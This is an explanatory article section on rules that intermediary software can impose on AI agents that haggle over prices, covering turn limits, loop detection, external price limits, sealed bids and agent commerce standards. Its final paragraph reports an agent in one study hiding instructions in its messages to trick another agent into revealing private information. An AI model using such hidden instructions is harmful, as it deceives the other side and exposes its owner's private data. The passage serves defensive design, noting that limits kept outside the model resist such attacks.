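If a model ignores an instruction to stop haggling, the software that carries messages between the agents can still block its messages. Whoever writes that software can therefore set rules that limit most of the damage without changing either model. But most of these rules also prevent some good deals, and several shift the price towards one side.

### Ending a haggle that goes nowhere

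Deadlock and runaway messages can continue only while the loop keeps running, so the obvious rule is a turn limit. At the prices assumed earlier, a haggle of twenty messages costs about 17 cents. Ten rounds seem to be enough for most price haggles, since Liang and Xu's agents rarely reached that limit without a deal. The program should also show both agents how many turns are left, because Sehgal and colleagues' agents did well with a limit they could count.

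A turn limit doesn't resolve a stuck haggle. If the seller's agent is still asking $85 and the buyer's agent is still offering $80 when the turns run out, the owners lose the same $30 of surplus as they would after 300 messages, though they pay for fewer messages.

The limit also favours whichever agent makes the last offer. The program could choose that agent by lot, or it could stop haggles at random so that nobody knows which offer is the last. Suppose it ends the haggle with probability *q* after each refusal. To both sides, a dollar one refusal from now is then worth 1 − *q* dollars, and Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer a share of

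1 / (2 − *q*)

If each refusal has a 5% chance (*q*) of ending the haggle, the agent that makes the first offer gets 51.3% of the surplus in equilibrium, so going first gives it little advantage. But a haggle that needs four refusals has a 19% chance of ending before the agents agree.

Another option is to charge for delay. In theory, even a small flat fee per refusal can decide the whole price. Suppose each refusal costs the seller 10 cents and the buyer 20 cents, and both know that the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $90. The seller asks for $90. If the buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, the seller can refuse it for 10 cents and ask for $90 again, so a counteroffer can save the buyer at most 10 cents. Since refusing costs the buyer 20 cents, the buyer pays $90.

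With a percentage charge, if delay costs the seller 1% of the remaining gain and the buyer 2%, a seller who goes first gets 67% of the surplus instead of all of it. Real agents would probably respond less than this, as they did to the patience figures in Liang and Xu's prompts. They won't respond at all unless the prompt mentions the charge.

Token limits restrict output that a turn limit doesn't, such as 2,500 tokens of private reasoning before each short message. But a crude token limit can damage the message itself. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) describes a sales test in which the software cut off the end of 19 of the agents' 95 messages because they were too long. The price often comes at the end of a message, so it needs a separate field.

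In the basic loop an agent can't leave by staying silent, but if offers expire, the software can treat a lapsed offer as a refusal. Expiry also protects a seller who has since sold the chair to someone else from being held to an old offer. If the agents have no clock, it makes sense to count the expiry in turns. A very short expiry is close to a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and an agent can use it as a bluff if it can repeat the offer a turn later.

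Agents also need a way to show that they have finished negotiating. The software could let an agent mark a price as final, after which the other agent can only accept or refuse. This would have stopped the weak buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its bottom line. But the first agent to use the marker could get most of the surplus. If the seller opens with a final price of $89, the buyer gains $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. To reduce this risk, the software could allow final prices only after each side has made, say, two offers.

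An agent that can leave may also leave too early. Some of Oh and colleagues' sellers gave up on deals that more rounds might have closed. Albayaydh and Zhao require an agent that leaves to give a reason code, which would help its owner tell a sensible refusal from a premature one.

### Noticing that the offers have stopped moving

A program can detect a repetition loop more reliably by comparing the agents' prices than by comparing their words, because models rephrase. If both agents have just repeated their last price, more messages are unlikely to help. The older monotonic concession protocol ends the talks at that point.

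An agent can evade this rule by moving one cent at a time. A minimum step of a dollar prevents that, but the agents will then miss some deals where the bargaining range is narrower than the step. If the seller needs $74.20 and the buyer can pay $74.80, no whole-dollar price suits both.

Nakatsu and Wang tested automatic detection in October 2026, though with sales pitches instead of a price haggle. Three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to win a meeting with a sceptical fund executive by drafting messages and voting on which to send. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the executive's replies, but a fixed program decided whether to grant the meeting by searching the pitch for certain word patterns. The test covered six configurations, with five runs each.

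Without special guidance, the agents fell into what Nakatsu and Wang call polite loops. The executive rejected each fluent, on-topic message, and the next message made the same approach in new words. This happened in all five runs, and the loop detector stopped each one on the fourth turn, after 24 model calls. Two other configurations gave the agents written rules about how to pitch. In three of those ten runs, the first message won a meeting, using about a quarter of the usual tokens. The other seven got stuck in the same loop and used 17% to 38% more calls, because the added guidance required extra calls each turn.

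The detector limited how long stuck runs lasted, but it didn't lead to any meetings. Because it always stopped a stuck run on the fourth turn, we can't tell whether any would have recovered on the fifth.

The other three configurations tested recovery from a deadlock. The executive demanded that the agents open a link and sign a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade. A second detector recognised the deadlock in all 15 runs. In ten of them, the software then deleted the agents' copy of the conversation and sent a recovery message that Nakatsu and Wang had written in advance. The agents got the meeting in all ten of those runs and in none of the five without recovery.

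The comparison is lopsided because the software ended the five runs without recovery as soon as it detected the deadlock, so their agents had no chance to try anything else. The recovery message also contained every phrase the program was looking for. Nakatsu and Wang acknowledge that their test has a known solution and measures whether the system can carry it out. In five of the ten successful runs, a model first wrote its own recovery message. A second model approved four of the five, but a fixed word check rejected them all, and the software sent the prepared text instead.

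A prepared message could still be useful in a haggle, where the program can ask both agents for their final prices without needing any secret knowledge.

Deleting old messages would also save money. If each agent saw only 400 tokens of recent text instead of the whole transcript, a 300-message haggle would cost about $1.26 instead of $27.81. The agents would lose the record of each other's concessions, so the program should at least keep each side's latest binding offer.

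### Keeping concessions under control

A price limit is the easiest rule to enforce. The owner's program stores the limit and checks each offer or acceptance against it before sending it. This one check, made outside the model, would have blocked every sale that GPT-4.1 made to o3 at a loss.

The program must return a blocked message only to the agent that wrote it, since a notice to the other side would reveal the limit. It could also withhold the exact limit from the buyer's model and give it a target price instead, so that the seller's agent couldn't learn the budget by asking. But a model that isn't given its limit can't plan its concessions well, and it may waste turns finding the limit by trial and error.

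A price limit doesn't prevent bad deals within the limit. When Oh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 haggle under an ordinary prompt, it spent nearly its whole budget, and each purchase could have passed a price-limit check.

A one-way rule lets an agent move its offer only towards the other side's. This would have blocked the seller's price increases in the AgenticPay haggle over a used Rolex. It would also stop a buyer from lowering an offer after learning that the watch has a scratch, so the software needs an exception for new facts, and agents may abuse the exception.

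To stop a concession spiral, the software can forbid an agent to concede twice in a row while the other side's offer stays the same. Requiring offers to move only one way doesn't stop a spiral, because every step goes in the permitted direction. The ban on consecutive concessions would have made the seller's agent that dropped from $85 to $70 to $55 against an unchanging $50 stop at $70. If neither agent moves after that, the rule for repeated prices applies.

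### A checker between the agents

Albayaydh and Zhao built several such rules into a program that sits between two agents and reads every message before delivery. Each message is an offer, an acceptance or an exit. An offer carries a turn number and a deadline turn that nobody can change later, and an acceptance names the offer it accepts. The program returns invalid messages to their sender with an error, delivers suspicious but valid ones with a warning, and logs everything.

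Their rule that an agent may not make its offer worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason fits a price haggle badly. When the two sides are negotiating only price, every concession makes the conceding side's offer worse for itself, so agents would have to give reasons for ordinary steady bargaining, whether or not the other side was also moving. The rule suits their main experiment better, because the agents there divide two goods and can trade one for the other.

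There are 100 units of each good. Agent 1 values each unit of good A at 2 and each unit of good B at 1, and agent 2 has the opposite preferences. If agent 1 ends up with *a* units of A and *b* units of B, the total value to both is

300 + *a* − *b*

The best total is 400, when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the best. Albayaydh and Zhao had two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each negotiate with a copy of itself 30 times under each set of rules. The table shows the average percentage of the best total in completed deals, with the standard deviation (a measure of spread) in brackets.

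| Rules | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 75.3 (10.2) | 76.1 (9.3) |
| Fixed message format | 75.8 (15.2) | 83.5 (6.6) |
| Fixed format with checker | 78.2 (8.3) | 82.8 (5.8) |

In free chat, both models did about as well as if they had split each good evenly. The fixed format helped Scout find better trades. Scout's 83.5% is what the agents would get if each took 67 units of the good it preferred and 33 of the other. The smaller model stayed close to the even split under all three sets of rules, so rules about the form of an offer evidently don't help a weak model find a better one.

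Albayaydh and Zhao stress that the checker made results more consistent for both models. The spread fell by nearly half for the smaller model, which is unlikely to be chance, but the drop for Scout was small enough that it could be.

Every negotiation in a fixed format ended in a deal, but free chat did almost as well. The software initially counted three of the smaller model's 30 free-chat negotiations as failures. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts and found two were real agreements in wording it didn't recognise. In the third, an agent had written "ACCEPT" under its own new proposal. Software that requires an acceptance to name the other side's offer can catch that mistake at once.

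Agents using a strict format can also fail to agree. In another task, three agents limited to a fixed format had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao couldn't tell whether the strict format, the difficulty of getting three agents to agree or the weakness of the model caused the failures.

### Keeping a buyer in the buyer's role

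Echoing, where a buyer's agent starts to talk like the seller, needs a different kind of rule because the price may look normal. Shekkizhar and colleagues made agents fill in two fields in every reply, a short description of their own role and the message. The software passed on only the message, so the other agent never saw the description.

With this format, echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models in the three sales settings. Reasoning models without it averaged 32.8%, but that figure covers a different set of models. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which couldn't reliably combine tools with the fixed format. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the highest echoing rates, while GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 already had low rates, so the format's true effect is probably smaller than the difference between 32.8% and 9%.

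When agents were reminded of their identity every few turns, the conversation became disordered. Having agents state their role in every reply seems to work better and adds only a few tokens, but it can't guarantee that they will act in that role. An agent can give its role as "customer" and still offer $160 for a $140 room.

### Sealed prices instead of haggling

The most drastic rule replaces the haggle with a single sealed price from each agent, and the software compares the two. This prevents deadlocks, concession spirals and endless conversations. But the buyer has a reason to offer less than it would pay, and the seller to ask for more than it would accept, so some deals that would benefit both sides fail, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example.

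With several buyers, an auction can remove the reason to bid low. In the kind that Albayaydh and Zhao tested, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Each bidder also sends a coded fingerprint of its bid before revealing the number, so that no one can change a bid after seeing the others.

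The three bidders' values were 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 auctions. Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, but Llama 3.1's was 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100. These inaccurate bids did no harm here because the next bidder was far behind. If another agent had bid 95, a bidder who bid 100 would have won and paid 95 for an item worth 90 to it. The auction rules protect only agents that follow their logic, so a buyer still needs a price limit set outside the model.

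With only one buyer and one seller, there is no second bid to set the price, so sealed prices may work better as a last resort, after the agents have had a chance to haggle.

### One haggle under four rules

Suppose the chair's owners, with limits of $60 and $90, agree to these rules:

- Each message contains a new or repeated price, an acceptance of the other side's current price, or a refusal that ends the haggle. Any chat travels separately and binds nobody.
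- Each owner's own program blocks prices beyond that owner's limit.
- A new price must be at least $1 closer to the other side's. An agent can't concede twice in a row while the other side stands still.
- If both agents repeat their prices in succession, or after twelve messages, each submits one sealed final price that is no worse for the other side than its last offer. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. Otherwise, the haggle ends.

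Here is an invented run in which the seller's agent is inclined to give in.

| Message | Sender | Price | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | $100 | Delivers it |
| 2 | Buyer | $50 | Delivers it |
| 3 | Seller | $80 | Delivers it |
| 4 | Buyer | $50 | Delivers it and notes the repeat |
| 5 | Seller | $58 | Returns it to the seller's agent |
| 6 | Seller | $80 | Delivers it, then asks both for a final price |
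| 7 | Seller | $72, sealed | Holds it |
| 8 | Buyer | $76, sealed | Records a sale at $74 |

The seller's agent breaks two rules in the fifth message by offering $58. The offer is below the seller's $60 limit, and the buyer hasn't moved since the seller's last concession. With no rules, the buyer's agent could have accepted $58 and left the seller with a $2 loss. With only the price limit, the seller's agent might have dropped to $60 and given the buyer the whole surplus. At $74, the seller gains $14 and the buyer gains $16.

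Under the same rules, sealed prices of $78 from the seller and $72 from the buyer would have led to no sale, and the owners would have lost $30 of surplus. A buyer's agent might also hold at $50 on purpose, saving its real offer for the end. If both agents did that, the haggle would become a slow version of the sealed-price game, with the same lost deals.

None of the four rules prevents the agents from agreeing on a bad midpoint. Suppose the seller opens at $130, the buyer offers $50, the seller proposes the halfway price of $90, and the buyer accepts. Every message is valid, the price is within both limits, and the haggle ends in four messages, but the buyer's owner has gained nothing.

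A program could block that $90 deal as unfair only if it knew both sides' price limits, and owners would then have a reason to give it false ones. It is more practical for a buyer's owner to test the agent before using it, by running it against a scripted seller with different opening prices. If the final price moves half as far as the opening price, the owner needs a better prompt or model.

### Asking the owner

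Software can also pause a haggle and ask a person. In Anthropic's office market, an agent bought a snowboarder a board he already owned. Asking him first could have prevented that mistake, which no rule about prices or turns would have caught.

Asking an owner takes some of the human effort that the agent was supposed to save. If a haggle costs a person about $1.50 in time and trouble, as it did for the phone buyers on Taobao, asking about every offer makes little sense for a chair. When to ask depends on how much the owner could lose, which may be far more than the gap between the offers. Agents stuck at $78 and $72 are only $6 apart, but the whole $30 of surplus is at risk. If asking one owner has a one-in-ten chance of saving the deal, the question is worth $3 to the two sides together, about twice what it costs.

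A new standard takes this approach to contract terms. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes software that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. In its example, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes to stay within it.

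### What the commerce standards cover

Technology and payment companies have published several standards for agents that buy things. These standards include some of the rules above, but they mainly cover the purchase and include little about the haggle that may come before it.

**A2A** (Agent2Agent) is Google's standard for passing tasks and messages between agents. More than 150 organisations have adopted it, according to Albayaydh and Zhao. It gives each task a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed, rejected or cancelled, so one agent can cancel a task in a way the other's software understands. Two agents can haggle over A2A, but Albayaydh and Zhao point out that it has rules for transporting messages and none for their bargaining content. They propose adding their message format and fixed deadline as an extension. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a related standard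 that connects an agent to its tools, doesn't regulate bargaining content either.

**AP2** covers payment and has the strongest spending controls of the group. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is built around mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The owner approves the exact purchase if present, and otherwise signs constraints in advance, within which the agent completes the purchase. The payments company Eco lists the possible constraints as a budget, a range of amounts, permitted sellers and payment methods, dates, and rules for repeat purchases.

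The buyer could sign a mandate for one office chair at up to $90. If the agents settle on $74, the payment goes through. If the buyer's agent agrees to $95, the company that supplies the payment details must refuse. AP2 requires ordinary fixed code to do this checking, even if the company uses a language model for other tasks. The agent can't present another such mandate until it receives a formal rejection of the last one, which prevents it from using one permission to buy two chairs from two sellers.

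AP2 also recommends that an advance mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It sets no limit on turns and leaves the details of shopping to other standards. Its mandates limit what a buyer's agent can spend, so a seller who wants to enforce a $60 minimum needs separate software. The mandates also wouldn't have helped the buyer who paid $90 after the bad midpoint.

**The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)** lets an agent find products, fill a basket and pay without a custom connection to each shop. Its draft specification uses "negotiation" to mean two computer systems working out which versions and features they both support, not haggling over price. A shop can offer a discount through an extension. If the agents had haggled over the chair outside UCP, the shop could enter the result as $26 off the $100 list price.

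According to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference*, a checkout session expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time. If the session needs a person, the shop must supply a link where the person can take over. The protocol also has a command for cancelling a session (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). Two agents that reply within seconds could still exchange thousands of messages in six hours.

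Few shops seem to use UCP so far. In *Explaining UCP*, Rijo (2026) counted 26 sites using it in September, though the e-commerce company Shopify has built the August 2026 version into its checkout tools.

The **Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)**, from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, does a similar job. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes three building blocks, which let an agent browse a catalogue and manage a basket; create, change and complete a checkout; and pass on a payment token that stands in for the buyer's card. The catalogue and checkout suit fixed-price sales, where the buyer accepts the shop's price or goes elsewhere. None of the three blocks lets an agent make a counteroffer.

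Meta and Sierra are developing another standard with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, explains that the standard covers how an agent finds a company, opens a session and signs in for a customer. The customer decides whether the agent may only read information or also make changes. Neely objects that such a standard can determine which agents get access but leave open who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

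An owner who combined these standards today could cap the buyer's spending, set an expiry date and cancel an unfinished purchase. The agents, or the people who run them, would still have to decide who speaks when, how many offers to allow, whether an agent can take back a concession and what to do when neither side changes its offer.

### Norms for agents that bargain

Developers may fill part of that gap by shaping how their models behave. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is working on negotiation norms for its models. The newspaper's unnamed sources say the company is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of an AI on the other side. It wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. Anthropic declined to comment.

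Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as how to be loyal to the client without running over the other party. Anthropic's book swap shows why this is difficult. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better for their owners, while some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one. An owner might admire that choice or see it as a needless concession.

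According to the same report, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This resembles an AP2 mandate, but it could cover conduct as well as money. For example, it might require the agent to ask before paying more than $80, or allow it to give up some profit to be fair. If the document works only as an instruction to the model, it may have a limited effect, since Anthropic found in the book swap that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Separate software would enforce the $80 rule more reliably, but it can't easily check whether a concession was fair.

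Norms also bind only the agents whose developers adopt them. In one of the more than 180,000 negotiations that Vaccaro ran, an agent hid instructions in its messages to trick the other into revealing private information. A price limit in separate software would survive such an attack because the model can't change it. The model also can't reveal the limit if it has never seen it.
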